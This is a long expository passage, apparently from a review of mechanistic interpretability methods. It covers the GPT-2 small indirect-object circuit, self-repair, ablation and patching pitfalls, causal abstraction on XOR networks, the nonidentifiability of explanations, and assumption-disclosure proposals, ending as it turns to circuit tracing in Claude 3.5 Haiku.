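Wang and colleagues proposed three tests, one of which, faithfulness, measures only the output. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, taken separately for each template. This average keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is. The score gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. They left the MLPs intact, however, and the model couldn't do the task without any of the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore depends on parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

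Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. If it does, the same damage should affect the circuit and the model in the same way. For a set K of heads, the test compares

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where F is the average score gap, C the circuit, M the whole model, and the backslash means "without". The difference should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But Wang and colleagues also built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the difference as large as possible, and this search produced differences of up to 3.09. That is almost the whole of the original gap, so the circuit leaves out something that the model relies on or can fall back on.

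A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. For every head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, with those removed, also removing the head in question changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. For some heads the effect was small.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads, the backup and negative name movers. Its score gap was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was within 0.46. The simpler circuit did poorly only on the completeness test, where it performed much worse than the model after they removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred the simpler circuit.

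### Heads that compensate for missing heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the score gap dropped by only 5% because eight other heads were now supplying the name.

A simple example of such redundancy is a network that computes output = max(a, b), where a and b are both 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither has a measured effect on its own, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Removing components in groups can detect this redundancy. So can starting from a run in which both are 0 and restoring only a, which returns the output to 1 and shows that a alone is enough. Neither method scales well, because 26 heads form about 67 million groups.

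In this example, both causes are at full strength before the ablation. The backup heads seemed different, since they appeared to start moving the name only after the name movers were ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw something similar when a model recalled facts. Ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. This surprised them, because a model is never ablated this way in use and the capacity to survive it looks like a waste of weights. Wang and colleagues had suggested that this capacity comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

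Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded the loss. They traced some of it to the final rescaling of the residual stream. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller overall, the rescaling enlarges what is left. They traced some more to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes.

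Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation requires no backup system. Suppose one head adds 1 to the score gap, and a later head always subtracts 0.6 times whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 0.4. If a researcher removes the first head, the second head's contribution rises from −0.6 to 0. The gap falls by 0.4 rather than 1, which looks as if the second head compensated for the loss, even though it followed the same formula throughout.

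Complete removal can't distinguish this from a head that switches on after damage, because the later head's contribution rises in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They took 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their natural value (a dose of +1), through the midpoint (0), to their value on the partner sentence (−1). At each dose λ they measured the contribution E of the later heads and fitted the line

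$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A head that switches on would give a flat stretch followed by a rise, while one that always opposes the name movers should give a straight line with a negative slope γ. Seven of the ten heads that the change could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. The lines also predicted most of the contributions at intermediate doses left out of the fitting. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, while the five backup heads among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127.

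On this task, most of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues measured came from a head that opposes the right answer and did so less when the signal for that answer was weaker. The intermediate doses show that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear, and it levels off beyond −1. Their experiment also differs from the original, in which Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. Their results can be explained without a separate emergency mechanism for the seven heads in this range, but they don't rule one out elsewhere.

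### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% faithfulness score depends on several choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead cut the connections outside the circuit, keeping to its specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is worrying because cutting connections matches the original hypothesis more closely than ablating heads. The score tended to fall when they took replacement values from individual three-name sentences rather than from an average,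 or when they ablated at every token position.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's score gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit scores 80%. Wang and colleagues calculated their figure this way. If the researcher first computes a percentage for each sentence, the results are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Both calculations are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either result that the circuit fails to match the model on both sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely in the real circuit. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's gap is close to zero.

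They conclude that the choice of ablation helps determine which task the circuit must explain. Replacing heads' outputs with their average over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Setting the outputs to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name at all. They advise researchers to decide which of these tasks the circuit should explain, match the test to the form of the claim, and describe the procedure exactly.

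The same ambiguity affects benchmarks for automatic circuit discovery. Miller and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Substituting values from another input therefore preserves the position information, but setting the connection to zero destroys it.

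Arthur Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit when they tested three discovery methods against it. But all three methods find components by substituting values from other inputs, so they could not be expected to include the connection. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then scored all three against the circuit that such substitutions imply. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly. The earlier mismatch came from different definitions of the circuit, and ranking methods by their overlap with any published circuit can penalize them for the same reason.

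A newer problem with using the indirect-object circuit as an answer key is that language models have been trained on descriptions of it. An automated researcher could therefore score well from memory, without running any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists its "canonical heads" from the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

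### Patching a direction can open an idle path

Patching a whole head shows that the head matters, but not which feature in its output is responsible. To test a feature, researchers often patch a single direction. They replace only the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where h comes from the run they edit, h′ from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1. One way to find v is distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction by training until the patch changes the output as intended.

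Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can succeed by using a path that is normally idle. Their simplest example has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The output y always equals the input x. Unit h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Unit h3 carries the signal from x to y.

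A researcher could also patch the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect from replacing the signal, even though h3 still holds 1. The runs differ along v only because of h1, which can't influence the output, but the patch carries that difference into h2, which can. Patching h1 or h2 separately would not change the output.

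Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP to carry the order of the two names, then patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. This reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%, where a 100% reduction would close the gap and a larger one would favour the wrong name. Patching the entire MLP widened the gap by 8%.

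The MLP has 3,072 units but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream after layer 8 had an effect of 140.7%, which fell only to 127.5% after a similar correction. A third direction, which they calculated from the name movers' attention without training on the output, had an effect of 111.5%. They recommend checks of this kind, including comparison with a patch of the whole component, before concluding that a direction represents a feature.

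Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had used distributed alignment search in their own work, disputed the idea of an illusion in a 2024 reply. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. The three-unit network itself shows how much depends on the description. Instead of h1, h2 and h3, it is possible to use three other perpendicular directions:

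$$p = h_1 + h_2, \qquad q = h_1 - h_2 + 2h_3, \qquad r = -h_1 + h_2 + h_3.$$

The output is then y = p + r. On every natural input, p = x, q = 3x and r = 0. In this description, p carries the signal and q has no effect on the output. The supposedly illusory patch replaces p, as a good patch should, while patching h3 works by making r nonzero.

Both descriptions fit the network exactly, so the patch's effect can't show which direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for their small example, but point out that in GPT-2 the corresponding change of description would have to mix activations from different components. The MLP could also contain two genuine signals about name order that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their results suggest that every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair. Their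 argument is reasonable, but it rests on what seems plausible for a trained network and not on a further experiment.

### States the network never reaches by itself

The patched activations (3, 2, 1) can't occur in a normal run, because h2 is always 0. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce such states. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of one natural point, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper also examines three methods used on language models: adding the average difference between two groups, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three moved the activations away from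 their natural distribution.

Ordinary ablations of the indirect-object circuit have a related problem. For each pair of sentences, Ahmad and colleagues calculated where a name mover's average value would fall on their dose scale if it replaced the head's actual value. The average fell outside the range between the head's values on the two sentences for 8% of pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6.

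Whether such a departure matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues consider it harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the later computation. That happens when the next weights cancel the change, or when later layers depend only on whether a number is positive and the patch changes only its size. Researchers sometimes need an unnatural state. In the network whose units h1 and h2 always agreed, only an edit that made them differ could show which one the output used.

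The harmful case is an intervention that works through a route that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues' example has three units that read four activations:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than 0. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only u1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only u2. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units.

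To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B example becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now assigns it to class A. But u1 and u2 are still 0, and the answer changed only because u3, which no natural example activates, rose to 0.5. Anyone who looked only at the output would think the edit had confirmed how the network recognises class A.

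An unnatural state can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the edited activations still lead to class A in one context, but a context signal above 0.75 changes the answer to a third class, C, which no signal below 1 could do without the edit. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend varying the contexts and reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from natural ones.

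Their remedy is to add a penalty when training a direction. The penalty grows as the patched activations move away from the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the relevant variables. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights, a light penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a small artificial task, training with a version of this penalty alone reduced the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions worked better on classes left out of training.

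However, an average isn't necessarily a natural state, as the four-activation example shows. The average of its two class A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 for that input, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. A patch can be in the middle of the natural activations and still not work like any of them. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of using a hidden route but can't eliminate it. They also have no general method for distinguishing harmful departures from harmless ones.

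### New sentences and retrained models

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict where the model would fail. If it finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. So they inserted a short sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. With this addition, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

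The result supports the circuit's account of duplicate detection, but it also reveals a gap in the explanation. If GPT-2 small simply discarded every repeated name, it would have no name left to output, yet it still preferred the right one in about three quarters of the sentences. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis of the original sentences had not covered.

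*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the search to six models, including GPT-2 small, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It uses 165 sentence frames to look for small sets of directions at two places, the second mention of the subject and the end of the prompt. Intervening on these directions reversed the answer in every model. In some models, a larger set of directions at just one of these places was enough for the original frames. But these single-place explanations fell short on 27 new frames with 40 new names, and on Wang and colleagues' templates.

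Another way to test a circuit is to train the model again. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the task. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another sentence made the model switch to the corresponding answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five needed two.

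These numbers are consistent with the 26-head circuit, which also includes the heads that compute the answer at earlier tokens. They show that equally accurate models can have different circuits, and that the size of a circuit depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. With a threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed three heads. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

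He and colleagues treat a claim such as "at most three heads are enough" as a statistical hypothesis and keep intervening until the evidence reaches a chosen error rate. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold, so against a 90% threshold, a set of heads that succeeds 92% of the time takes about four times as many trials to confirm as one that succeeds 94% of the time. In seven more recent models with up to 7.6 billion weights, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in this way. The method gives a known error rate for the claim that a set of heads is sufficient, but only for the kind of intervention and sentence tested, and it doesn't establish what the heads do.

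Later work on GPT-2 small has supported several of the functions that Wang and colleagues proposed. McDougall and colleagues independently found that head 10.7, the head with the strongest opposition in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. Makelov and colleagues located the signal about name order in the residual stream between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, as Wang and colleagues had proposed. The weakest part of the explanation is still the claim that it is complete, which the results of Wang and colleagues' own search had already cast doubt on in 2022.

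## A small logic network with many passing explanations

The circuit in GPT-2 small passed several tests, but nobody knows how many other circuits would have passed them, because the model has too many possible circuits to check. A network with a handful of neurons avoids this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations and test each one. They wanted to know whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means the available evidence fits only one explanation, or one defined set of equivalent explanations.

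The main example is XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

### Two algorithms with the same truth table

One way to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, is to check whether at least one is 1 and whether they are not both 1, then output 1 if both statements are true. We call this the at-least-one algorithm. Another way, which we call the only-one algorithm, is to check whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then output 1 if either statement is true.

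| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can tell which algorithm a network uses from its intermediate values, but not from the last column, because both algorithms always give the same output. Suppose the researcher runs the network on (0, 0) and replaces one intermediate value with its value from (1, 1). If the network uses the at-least-one algorithm, changing "at least one" from 0 to 1 makes the output 1, because "not both" is still 1. If it uses the only-one algorithm, the output stays at 0, because "only A" and "only B" are 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

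It is easy to build a network for each algorithm:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ A+B), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ A+B-1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

$$g_1 = \max(0,\ A-B), \quad g_2 = \max(0,\ B-A), \quad y = g_1 + g_2$$

The h network follows the at-least-one algorithm, because h1 is above 0 when at least one input is 1, and h2 is above 0 only when both are. The g network follows the only-one algorithm. In the h network, copying the value of h1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives an output of 2, which counts as 1 if the cutoff is 0.5. In the g network, swapping values between runs on those two inputs never changes the output.

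Unusual inputs can also distinguish these two networks. For (2, 0), the h network outputs 0 and the g network outputs 2. XOR has no correct answer for (2, 0), so an explanation has to be judged by what the network does with such an input, not by what the task requires. But sometimes even testing every possible input is not enough, as with the earlier network whose two units both copied x. Agreement under intervention is therefore a stricter test than agreement on outputs.

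Testing explanations by changing a network's internal values can still leave more than one. Imagine a network whose first hidden layer computes "at least one", "not both" and a copy of A. The second hidden layer uses these three values to compute "only A" and "only B", and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Changing "at least one" or "not both" has the effect that the at-least-one algorithm predicts, and changing "only A" or "only B" has the effect that the only-one algorithm predicts, so both explanations pass every such test. Both are true, because they describe different layers and fit together into a longer account. But someone who had found only one of them would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

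### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

The swaps in these examples are called interchange interventions. A researcher chooses a base input and a source input, runs the system on the base, and fixes one variable at the value it has on the source. This is activation patching done twice, once in the network and once in the algorithm, to see whether the results match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which they do:

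$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs for each variable, and a perfect score is 1.

This test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. They want a description of a network that is simpler than its weights and activations but still faithful to them. An algorithm is such a description if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's states so that interventions have corresponding effects in both.

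*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) has a compact version of the definition. Divide the network's neurons into groups, with one group for each variable of the algorithm and another for neurons that correspond to nothing in it. For each variable, choose a function that turns its group's activations into the variable's value. Let τ be the translation these functions produce together. The algorithm H is then a constructive causal abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that sets whole groups,

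$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here Solve gives the value of every variable once the computation has finished, and ω(i) is the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. In the h network, the group for "at least one" contains only h1, and its function gives 0 if h1 is 0, and 1 otherwise.

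A perfect IIA does not guarantee that this definition is met, because IIA compares only final answers and uses only values that some input produces. For example, moving h1 from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1. The h network never produces −1 on the four ordinary inputs, but this still counts as a match because the algorithm's answer is 0 and any output below 0.5 counts as 0.

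In larger networks, researchers expect a variable to be spread over many neurons. So they put a layer's activations through an invertible function called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the map. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small, trains the map to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible.

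### Testing every candidate

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to explain a network. A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the circuit's parts do, or choose an algorithm and then search the network for it.

To test the circuit-first strategy, the researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to every neuron in each circuit, layer by layer. A neuron can often fit more than one gate. For example, h1 has the values 0, 1 and 2, so it acts as OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and as AND if it is between 1 and 2. A set of gates is a valid interpretation if it fits the activations all the way to the output. In the h network, reading h1 as AND fails this check because h2 is also AND. Both would be 0 for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which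 need different outputs.

In the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers took a formula for XOR, tried to match its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 for the same example and does not explain the difference.) A search of the same network for only two algorithms, at-least-one and only-one, found both, with 159 perfect matches in total.

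The totals include very different kinds of disagreement. The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Four of them assign the same gates to all the hidden neurons and differ only in the output gate. In these four, the two neurons that feed the output always have opposite values. The four output gates agree on those values and differ only when both neurons are 0 or both are 1, which no input to the network causes. Two interventions, one for each combination, could reduce the four interpretations to one.

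The algorithm-first search of that network used 56 formulas and found perfect matches for four. One is "at least one, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which says the same thing in different words and matches the same neurons. The other two add a redundant step. None of the four uses "only A" or "only B", so the causal test ruled out the only-one algorithm here. The explanations it left open differed mostly in wording, redundant steps and location in the network. Méloux and colleagues count explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons as incompatible, because they imply different causal paths through the network. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network, but matters less to someone who only wants to know how it computes XOR.

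The averages also suggest that interventions leave far fewer possible explanations. In the standard setup without noise, networks averaged about 107,000 circuit interpretations but fewer than 10 perfect causal matches, which covered an average of 2.7 algorithms. The comparison is rough because the two searches consider different candidates.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of passing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one causal match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Many of these figures are lower bounds because, for this experiment, Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

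Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In a network with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates it was trained to compute at once rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. This is probably because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. It is therefore unclear what to expect of a language model, which is far larger but also has far more to do.

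They tested only one larger network, an image classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these also works when combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole classifier has at least that many. A bigger network can therefore contain many working circuits, but the search covered only a tiny part of this one, so it doesn't show how the number grows with network size.

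### Alignment maps that can fit anything

All these matches used the neurons as they were. An alignment map gives the researcher more freedom, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when there is no limit on its complexity. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

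- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

XOR shows why this works. Because each input produces different activations, a map can convert them into two parts, the value of "at least one" and a record of which input the network received. Moving the value of "at least one" from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) combines the value 1 with a record of (0, 0), which no input produces. The definition doesn't restrict where the inverse map sends this combination, so the map can send it to activations that lead to an output of 1, as the algorithm requires.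 The same method works for any other algorithm. In effect, the map is a lookup table with the right answer for each combination, and the network only needs to have some state that leads to that answer.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. In one experiment, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, the match with the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer. With complex nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the match exceeded 80% with the most complex map. But for an algorithm that copies the first list and works out the rest at the end, the match stayed near 50%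 with every kind of map, probably because even the complex ones were not powerful enough.

They then turned to the indirect-object task and to Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't apply to these models, because they can't do the task, so the result is evidence separate from the theorem. Since they have learned nothing, they contain no algorithm for finding indirect objects, and the trained map must have supplied most of the algorithm.

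The model with 410 million weights began to solve the task only about 3,000 steps into training. The most complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the beginning, while linear maps improved roughly as the model did.

### Restricting the map

The last result suggests allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Linear maps are appropriate if networks store information linearly, but researchers would like to use causal abstraction to find out whether they do. A linear map would miss a variable stored in some other way, and this has happened in small networks trained to repeat sequences. For pretrained large language models, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with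 a nonlinear representation, which makes the restriction more plausible for those models but doesn't prove that it is correct.

Even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested an algorithm that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one ("the woman are"). Suppose one direction d in the activations is 1 for feminine subjects and −1 for masculine ones but has no influence on the verb. Another direction s makes the verb plural when it is positive and singular when it is negative. A researcher could describe the same activations by the two numbers

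$$u = d, \qquad w = s - 2d.$$

For a sentence about a man, let d = −1 and s = −1, so w = 1. Moving u from a sentence about a woman sets d to 1 but leaves w at 1, so s must be 1 + 2 = 3, and the verb becomes plural. The change in s comes entirely from the researcher's choice of coordinates. In Pythia-1b, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender control the verb in this way.

This resembles the idle path that Makelov and colleagues found, except that s may be a direction the model normally uses. The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm, which is harder to dismiss than the claim that gender determines verb number. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Using the slightly more flexible map, the researchers found a "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B that they could not find with a plain rotation. Changing it moved the answer by ten,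 as expected if the model carries a one. But when they deleted the variable's two dimensions, accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other parts of the model could have compensated, so this is strong evidence against the carry variable but not proof. Restricting maps to rotations makes false matches harder to construct, but the paper proves that they remain possible under stricter conditions.

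### What new inputs can rule out

Lookup tables usually fail on cases they do not contain. On the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps did well on new sentences that used the same names as the training data, but IIA was low when the test names were different. A good test therefore has to change whatever the map could have memorised, so researchers need some idea of what that is.

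Testing on new inputs isn't always enough to choose between explanations. The gender and carry maps also worked on examples left out of their training. XOR has only four ordinary inputs, and every explanation in the enumeration already handles them correctly. A researcher who relies on new inputs can't make claims about inputs that differ from the tested ones in some untested way, and may still be left with several explanations that generalise equally well.

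### Equivalent or merely useful explanations

Some differences between explanations may not be worth resolving, such as the difference between "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its method tests whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying it. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of the network it was made from or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to each about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer to the network it was made from,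 the score is 0.

One test compared networks built to recognise whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two counted the numbers. Networks with the same design had high similarity scores. Different sorting designs averaged 0.43 with each other, but sorting and counting designs averaged only 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored at least 0.73 with models in their own family and 0.13 with models in the other. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

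If the method is reliable, an explanation of a small Pythia model could also apply to a larger one. But knowing that two models work the same way doesn't explain how they work. The method also still has two of the problems it was meant to avoid, because it needs an initial circuit to determine which parts are safe to change, and it measures similarity with linear transformations. More generally, someone who accepts a set of explanations can rely only on the predictions they all share.

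Méloux and colleagues consider it defensible to also judge an explanation by its usefulness. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, it may not need to be the only one. They suggest that Makelov and colleagues' dispute with Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues was partly about this, since Wu and colleagues defended their method by arguing that its results predict and control behaviour.

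The carry variable is useful for changing a sum by ten, but it wrongly predicts the effect of deleting those dimensions. Researchers who choose an explanation for one purpose therefore have to test it again before using it for another. This matters most for purposes that are hard to test beforehand, such as predicting how a model will behave in a situation that hasn't yet arisen.

Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation in their networks by simplicity or by the number of components removed. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from the simplest one.

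### Stating the assumptions

Each of these replies depends on an assumption that researchers often leave unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule borrowed from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to say what must be true for their data to establish it. Interpretability researchers would have to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

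For the indirect-object circuit, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit contains all the paths that matter, patching does not activate other paths, and the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Their criticism of the original paper is somewhat harsh, because Wang and colleagues did test whether the circuit was complete and reported large failures. But the example also shows how the rule could help, since Makelov and colleagues later found a case where patching activates another path.

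Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so. One person rated all the papers, which were not a random sample. In a second survey, two people rated 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to mention one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

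Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that the rule is premature or will produce boilerplate. They answer that the rule doesn't require a particular theory of causation, and that reviewers should insist on assumptions that could turn out to be false. For the h network, a useful statement might be that it follows the at-least-one algorithm, assuming that each step happens in a single neuron and any output above 0.5 counts as 1. A reader could then check whether the conclusion still holds with a different cut-off, or when the search allows steps to be spread over several neurons.

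## Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku through a replacement model

A computer can list every circuit in an XOR network with six hidden neurons, but not in a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's neurons would also be hard to use in an explanation, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method meant to get around both problems. They train a more readable model to reproduce the activations of the one they want to understand, trace how this replacement model reaches an answer, and test what they find on the original. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

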